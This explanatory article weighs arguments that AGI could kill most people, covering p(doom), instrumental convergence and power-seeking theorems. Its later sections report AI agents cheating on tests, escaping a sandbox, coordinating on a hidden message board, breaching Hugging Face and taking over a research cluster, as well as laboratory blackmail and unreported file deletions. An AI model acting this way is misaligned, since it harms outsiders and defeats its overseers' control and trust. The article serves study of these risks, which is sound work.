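# Could AGI kill most of humanity, and how does that risk compare with the harm AI already does?

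## What the claim says and what it is compared with

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) think that future AI could kill most or all of the people on Earth. Other experts find this implausible, or think the harm AI already does to jobs, learning and fair treatment deserves attention first. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The debate stayed mostly within the field until September 2026, when a resignation brought it to a mass audience.

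On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then for four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that some who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), he believes that OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff have, but continue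 because they trust no rival to act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger replied the same night, saying that Coxon was correct and putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a further post, which Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also carried, Hubinger said that the risk from present models was low and that the worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the making of the next. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the 10% is Hubinger's own figure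 and that Anthropic has not adopted it.

Axios summarized this as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which combines two different statements. Coxon reported what colleagues believe, gave no probability, and named a date about four years off. Hubinger gave a personal probability and a window that extends to 2036. Both statements are fairly good evidence, but only of what well-placed people think. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior staff worry most. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, still grants in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* that a substantial group at the leading laboratories, though perhaps not a majority, shares Coxon's views.

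Coxon also did not stand to gain from Anthropic's share price. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his shares would vest. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he kept a stake in OpenAI and promised in November to give the value of that stake to AI safety organisations. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He warned about where the AI race leads and disclosed no misconduct, which is one reason some critics called his warning vague.

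The post had over 115 million views a day later. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted more than 150 million on 10 September, and the copy embedded in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, shows 167 million. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Within days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the speaker of New York's City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported.

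Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since the American public had already turned against data centres. He also borrows the term "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about the odds.

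### AGI, superintelligence and agents

The systems in dispute are developed from language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training turns a language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. It can browse the web, write and run code, and operate other software with little supervision. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* observes that this gives an agent many more opportunities than a question-answering program to behave in ways its makers did not expect.

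By late 2026 the best of these systems are better than people at much of mathematics and programming. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and long-open question about the equations of fluid flow. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Lambert still finds current models badly limited in intuition and creativity.

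Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do, but people use the term loosely. According to a Fox Business headline, Nvidia's chief executive at the time declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, while Lambert thinks the term is nearly meaningless. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Nobody in the dispute thinks it exists yet.

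AGI could lead to superintelligence because AI research is intellectual work, which an AGI could by definition do. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit parent in September 2026. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he describes a loop in which better training methods yield more and better automated researchers, who then find better training methods. He calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the loop might be strong enough to produce superintelligence within six months of full automation. Lambert expects human bottlenecks and gaps in the models' abilities to make the loop far weaker. If Christiano is right, the time between AGI and superintelligence could be too short to matter much, so any assessment of the dangers of AGI would also have to cover superintelligence.

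### Four outcomes

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes disaster. They do not agree on what counts. Some mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. Four outcomes need keeping apart:

- **Extinction** is the death of every human being.
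- **The death of most people** means, at today's population, more than four billion dead. It leaves survivors, who might rebuild.
- **A global catastrophe** starts lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, which today means over 800 million people.
- **Disempowerment** is a lasting loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. People might live on, even comfortably, while AI systems take every decision that matters and nobody can take control back.

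Extinction is also the death of most people, and the death of most people within a few years is also a global catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot think extinction more likely than a global catastrophe. Disempowerment does not depend on how many people die. An AI could seize control and spare nearly everyone, and a war could kill billions but leave the survivors in charge of their affairs. The common term "existential catastrophe" obscures the difference between death and disempowerment because it covers both extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, which people may survive.

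People use the same figure, 10%, for the risk of different outcomes from AI. Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. Nolan treats this as a close match to the typical answer of 10% in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, but that question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030. Such a catastrophe could leave seven billion people alive. Someone could also quote 10% for the death of most people, and a listener who heard only the number couldn't tell which outcome was meant.

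The same beliefs can also produce different p(doom) figures. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of taking permanent control, and that half of such takeovers would kill most people and a tenth would kill everyone. That person's p(doom) is 10%, 5% or 1%, depending on what the interviewer meant by doom.

Christiano gives his own estimates for an irreversible loss of control, and says separately that if it happens "most people could die". *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts near-certain extinction, combines the two outcomes in a single figure for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. An MIT panel of 272 experts applied it to anything above one million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Forecasting Research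 Institute's threshold is roughly 800 times as many deaths.

### The steps the claim needs

Hubinger did not spell out how AI would come to kill everyone, as GDN Online noted. Nobody is predicting that a chatbot will turn murderous. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar, in a television segment on TPT, agreed that the warnings describe a chain of events involving a much more capable future system. Reduced to its parts, the chain is this:

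1. Somebody builds an AI whose goals conflict with what people want or need.
2. That AI, alone or together with others, gains enough power to override the people who try to stop it.
3. It has the physical means to kill on an enormous scale.
4. It has a reason to kill, either to remove opposition or because its projects leave people no way to live.

In Prothom Alo's article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example that includes all of them. An AI that has escaped control concludes that people are obstructing its goals, and uses robots to make and spread new pathogens. The obstruction is both the conflict and the reason, the escape gives the AI power, and the robots and pathogens are the means.

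Any step in the chain can fail, and the outcome depends on which one does. If an AI has conflicting goals but little power, its owners switch it off. If it has power but no reason to kill, humanity is disempowered but most people survive.

The claim is true only if all four steps hold, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets about 6% for the whole claim, while 80% per step gives about 41%. Hubinger's 10% corresponds to about 56% per step. People who differ moderately about the steps can therefore differ widely on the total. A ten-year deadline lowers everyone's figure further, because someone must also build such an AI in time.

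Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An AI able to override every government would almost certainly have physical means, so a person who doubts step 3 when looking at today's systems may have to accept it almost entirely if step 2 has happened. Treating the four steps as independent therefore makes the claim look less likely than it is.

People can also use AI to cause mass death without many of the steps in the chain. A terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus does not need the AI to have its own goals or be able to overpower anybody. The group already has the motive and needs only the physical means. War is similar because governments already have weapons and enemies, so AI need only make the weapons deadlier or the decisions hastier. Russell expects human misuse to be the greater risk over "the next year or two". Even a sound argument that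 AI will never seek power would not reduce these dangers. Another of Russell's examples combines a hostile AI with human action. In it, the AI hacks early-warning systems and so persuades people to start a nuclear war.

### The harms on the other side of the comparison

Present harms are the damage AI already does. Prothom Alo's article mentions two, job losses and machines that discriminate against minorities, and notes that some people argue talk of extinction distracts from these problems. Present harms also include loss of privacy and a decline in the quality of published text or in what students learn.

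Present harm and future catastrophe can't be sharply separated. The attack on Hugging Face damaged the company, and it is also evidence about whether developers can keep control of their agents. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2026) objects to treating unemployment and extinction as separate issues, and expects that in likely scenarios they would happen together.

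Writing, editing and education are good places to examine the harm AI already does, because writers, editors and students work with text, as language models do. ChatGPT became available to all of them in late 2022, so researchers have had several years to run experiments and surveys. The extinction argument also starts from language models, whereas much of the older evidence on discrimination concerns quite different programs. In both fields, the harm is mixed with benefit. A chatbot that lets one student avoid thinking through an essay may explain algebra to another who has no tutor.

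These are probably not the most serious harms AI does now. A worker who loses a job, or an applicant rejected by a biased program, may suffer more than the reader of a badly edited article, so a comparison based only on text and schooling would understate the harm AI already does. But researchers can measure the harms to text and schooling. An editor can count the errors an AI put into a manuscript, and a teacher can test what pupils remember a month after the chatbot helped them.

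## Why a capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival

The first step in the chain is an AI whose goals conflict with what people need, which could arise without anyone wanting it. The usual argument for expecting such an AI has three premises: intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, training shapes what an AI does without determining the goal behind it, and almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to keep running and gather resources.

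An AI has a goal, in the sense used here, if it picks actions that bring about some outcome and adjusts them to still reach that outcome when circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. Even so, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine that can play chess, write emails and direct air traffic should have desires at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists three reasons people give for expecting AI to have goals: goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and a system that is somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, which supports the first reason. Such an agent has a goal at least until the task is done, but it is less clear whether it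 has any goals that outlast the task.

### Intelligence does not fix goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

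An AI could be very good at planning and still be willing to kill people. Many people's first objection is that such an intelligent system would work out that killing is wrong and refrain. Bostrom's reply starts from David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good moves nobody to act unless a desire goes with it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Skill at planning is what companies are selling and what makes an AI dangerous, so defining intelligence to include moral insight wouldn't remove the danger.

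The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow points out that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something chosen at random. But the thesis does mean that intelligence alone won't make an AI kind, so its goals depend on how developers make it.

### What training leaves open

In reinforcement learning, software gives an AI's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the numbers inside its network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alexander Turner (2024) calls it a confusion to conclude from this that the AI wants reward. Reward controls how strongly each training episode changes the network, and Turner knew of no case in which this had produced a system that deliberately sought reward. But the software scores only behaviour, so any two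 goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward.

A robot might be trained to look after a bed of tomatoes. Its developers can't cheaply measure the health of the plants, so as a proxy they reward the robot when its camera image contains few dry tomatoes. During training, only watering reduces the number of dry tomatoes in the image, and the robot eventually learns to water reliably. At least three goals would explain this behavior.

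| What the robot aims at | In training | With a bucket in reach | After heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy plants | Waters | Waters | Stops |
| No dry tomatoes in the camera image | Waters | Covers the camera | Stops |
| Water on the soil | Waters | Waters | Keeps watering and drowns the plants |

The training record fits all three goals equally well. The bucket would expose the robot that cares about its camera image, and rain would expose the one that cares about wet soil, but neither would expose both. More tests can rule out more goals, but developers cannot safely run the most important one, in which the AI has a real chance to overpower them.

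*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent exploited a faulty reward. In other cases the reward was sound, but the training situations were too similar. One agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well, so where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, and went on to strip places where there were few.

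These were very simple programs, and Thorstad doubts that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such mistakes. In an example from Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad suggested this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it rejected the idea and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad draws on Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that understanding morality makes language models much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. The problem has changed since Bostrom wrote, because developers no longer have to turn human values into a formula. A language model learns the concepts from text before anyone starts to reward it, and further training can build on them.

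The answer shows that the model understands what people value, but an AI that meant harm would understand that too, and would know which reply people hoped to read. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that rewarding a model for answers people like teaches it to do whatever earns approval, including flattery. One of his examples is GPT-4o itself, which became sycophantic as a direct result of training on human approval. How models behave when they can act is better evidence than what they say, but that evidence is mixed.

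Some researchers have argued that an AI is likely to end up with a wrong goal because there are so many of them. They reason that an AI could have any of countless goals and fake good behaviour to serve that goal, while few goals would make it behave well sincerely. Turner rejects this with an argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Almost every mathematical function that fits a sample of four-digit additions gives wrong answers to the remaining sums, so by the same reasoning a network trained on that sample should fail on them. Yet networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen. Training heavily favours some solutions over others, and counting the possible solutions does not show which ones it favours.

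That refutes the argument from numbers, but it doesn't establish that training favours the goal the developers had in mind. Only one simple rule fits a sample of additions, whereas "be honest" and "say what people like to hear" are both simple, and both fit much of what a chatbot gets rewarded for. Turner also limited the argument to models that learn from text and then receive light further training. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time to achieve outcomes in rich environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency".

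### Why most goals make survival and resources useful

The third premise is supposed to explain why an AI with a slightly wrong goal could be a danger and not just a nuisance. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

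Bostrom names five subgoals that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping its final goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists, and if someone changed the goal, it would work towards something else. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent seeks. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count again and again. On this view, people are a threat to the AI because they might switch it off, and they are also made of matter it could use.

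The argument is weaker when an agent has little reason to gather more resources. Bostrom allows that this may be the case if the agent lacks the technology to exploit them or has rivals of similar strength. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal analysis to reach a compatible conclusion, that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which option would give an agent the most power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence might be close to that position, though present-day coding agents are far from it.

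Philosophers also dispute individual items on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds that it does create some bias toward preserving them. This matters a great deal for safety, because an AI that was indifferent to having its goals changed would let its developers correct a mistake.

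### What Turner and colleagues proved

Before changing course, Turner had tried to put the third premise on a mathematical footing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an idealised agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent acts so as to collect the highest possible total, with rewards one step later counting for less by a factor γ. The power of a state s is how well such an agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

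POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest total reward the agent can achieve starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, the fraction turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and the average reward there is 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3.

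The theorem generalises this. Suppose the options open from one state include a copy of all the options open from another. Take any reward function and reshuffle, in every possible way, which states get which rewards. At least as many reshuffles will give the first state more POWER than the second as will give it less. A companion result shows that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the best policy avoids shutdown under most reshuffles, because shutdown closes off everything else. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised "most" to at least three-quarters in a small example with four states where the agent can stay for good. Shutdown is one of those four states, and it is the single best of them in at most a quarter of the reshuffles. In Pac-Man, which has thousands of such states, perhaps one reward function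 in a million would make it best to die at once.

All of this concerns perfect agents and reshuffled rewards, but trained systems are rarely perfect and developers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A trained system also doesn't necessarily pursue its reward function, which is why Turner later counted both papers among "irrelevant counting arguments". POWER in this sense is useful to a benevolent agent too. The paper conjectures but does not prove that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

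Thorstad adds an objection that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reshuffles favour going there. If real agents would go, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because one sheep-counting state is as good as another, then we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

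The objection is a good one against the theorem, but it doesn't undermine Bostrom's informal argument, which doesn't depend on the number of states. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to avoid being switched off because it can't make any while it is off. It would avoid Dreamland for the same reason.

### From useful power to total power

Something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow could do a great deal with a billion dollars but doesn't try to get it, because the attempt isn't worth what it would take. So Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were random, with each possible way the world could be scored independently. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Given three or more, it is somewhat biased towards options that leave less to chance. When it makes a series of decisions, it is also somewhat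 biased towards keeping its desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases that do exist "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the scores being independent. Gallow's agent scores a world with a million paperclips separately from a world with a million and one, so it can't simply want more of something. But companies train AI to pursue goals like profit and completed projects, which come in larger and smaller amounts, and resources usually help to increase them. Harms notes that in most training tasks an AI that loses time or computing power is more likely to fail, so it could even learn to value such things for their own sake. Gallow has shown that rationality alone doesn't make an agent seek resources,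 but says it will take empirical work to find out whether the goals produced by real training do.

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to confuse: power would help with most goals, many agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third implies a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he had no chance of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI could also have wrong goals and be harmless, as in Thorstad's example of one that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. To be lethal, an AI would have to care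 far too little about what happens to people, or care so much about something else that people hardly mattered.

However, people and states already have some concern for others, and the second premise leaves open whether an AI will have any. States also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, which would not restrain an AI that had no rivals. Thorstad is right that such a strong claim needs a strong argument, and this is a major problem for anyone who is sure of disaster. It is less of a problem for Hubinger's figure of 10% or more, which requires only that severe misalignment be a serious possibility.

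### The argument for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are nearly sure that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, as they argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can produce the right behaviour without determining which preferences lie behind it. In an example from their book's online supplement, quoted by Harms, an AI learns to paint a barn red. It may have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely has a mixture of such preferences. While the AI is weak, they all lead it to paint the barn red. A much more intelligent AI would find better ways to satisfy them, which need not involve barns or people. Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants,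 partly by giving them a liking for sex, but those descendants invented contraception. They likewise expect that the world that best satisfies a superintelligence's odd mixture of preferences will almost never have people in it, and that living people would meanwhile compete with it for resources and get in its way.

Engineers normally deal with errors by watching things fail and trying again. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* argues that this would not work with an AI capable of killing everyone, because nobody would survive the first failure to try again. Developers can train and test an AI only while it is too weak for a failure to be that deadly. They must then trust that whatever they instilled will hold in a far more capable system and in new circumstances. Some faults will not show up in testing. For example, an AI can deliberately deceive its developers only once it is fairly capable,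 and from then on it will look well behaved.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die because they think survival requires a series of things to all go right on the first attempt, whereas critics tend to think extinction requires a series of things to all go wrong. The failures would not be independent, because they would share a cause, which is that nobody understands well enough what training puts into an AI. Yudkowsky does think the problem can be solved, and writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

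Harms, who shares the book's pessimism, attributes it to years of looking for solutions without finding any, and says that a reader who became equally sure from the book alone would probably be making a mistake. Much of the confidence therefore rests on experience that readers can't inspect. Turner also spent years on these problems and came away more optimistic.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, disputes the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, have foresight. They can train an AI in many different situations, inspect the results and punish any sign of hostility. The essay also finds no reason to expect an AI to have the kind of limitless goal that would make it want the whole world. Harms replies that foresight helps only with what developers foresee. Training can hardly cover technologies that do not exist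 yet, just as our ancestors' environment did not include condoms. Developers can also punish an attempt to seize power only if it happens in training, perhaps in a simulation, and a clever enough AI might recognise the simulation as a test.

Bentham's Bulldog estimates five probabilities: a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, 30% that better methods then fail too, 40% that no alarming near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. Multiplied together, these give 2.6%. Harms argues that the essay counts some of its evidence twice. The third figure applies only if ordinary training has failed, but the essay's reasons for optimism at that stage still include reinforcement learning and training in varied environments. If the failure of ordinary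 training makes the problem look harder, and the chance that better methods fail rises from 30% to 70%, the total becomes 6%. If the chance that nobody shuts the systems down also rises from 40% to 70%, the total is nearly 11%.

Near-certainty requires much higher probabilities. The book's claim assumes that someone builds the AI, so the first figure doesn't apply, but a total above 90% would still require each of the other four to be above 90%. Someone who thinks there is even a one-in-five chance that ordinary training suffices can't reach that total. Bentham's Bulldog puts that chance at 70%, largely because today's models seem friendly. Harms thinks they seem friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm, and would not believe them aligned even if they passed every test. The pessimists' view is therefore hard to check in advance, because good behaviour in current models hardly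 counts against it, even though bad behaviour supports it.

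## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

OpenAI and a group of outside reviewers have each published long accounts of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. We can learn more from the breach than from most laboratory tests because the agents attacked a real company.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to get a "flag", a hidden string that proves it got in. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards it applies to its public products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

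Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, which they also used to get onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

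The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the flags they already had.

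By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not whose model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

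Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a failure to act on several earlier warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a hacking test in which agents were again doing both, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July, but the people in charge didn't understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed two days later.

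OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the models' cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software setup used in its public product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests.

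Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Between three and six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, and none did.

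The review has serious limits. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question about the incident for assessing extinction risk.

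### A second incident in Britain

A week after OpenAI went public, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

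AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had thought that models with alignment training might not need that instruction. AISI does not yet know when the agent realized it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was a fictional exercise.

The recent incidents were probably not a stunt to show off the developers' products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators wondered whether they were. AISI sells no models, and Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

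### Blackmail and cheating in the laboratory

Nobody designed these incidents as experiments, so it is hard to tell which circumstances mattered. Laboratory tests give researchers more control but are less realistic.

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave 16 models from several companies control of the email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

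Other tests measure more ordinary misconduct. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

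AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked in its hacking tests cheated some of the time. When asked afterwards, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with and without such an instruction. The strictest instruction, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

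### Are newer models better behaved?

The rates have mostly fallen in recent generations, but not steadily.

| Test | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: cheating on hacking tasks | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; GPT-5.5: 11.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| OpenAI: going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Gray Swan: cheating on everyday tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |

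The AISI figures, reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, are based on 475 runs per model and changed little across three releases. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of training matter more. Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating on METR's tests than any earlier public model. OpenAI's large improvement came only after the breach.

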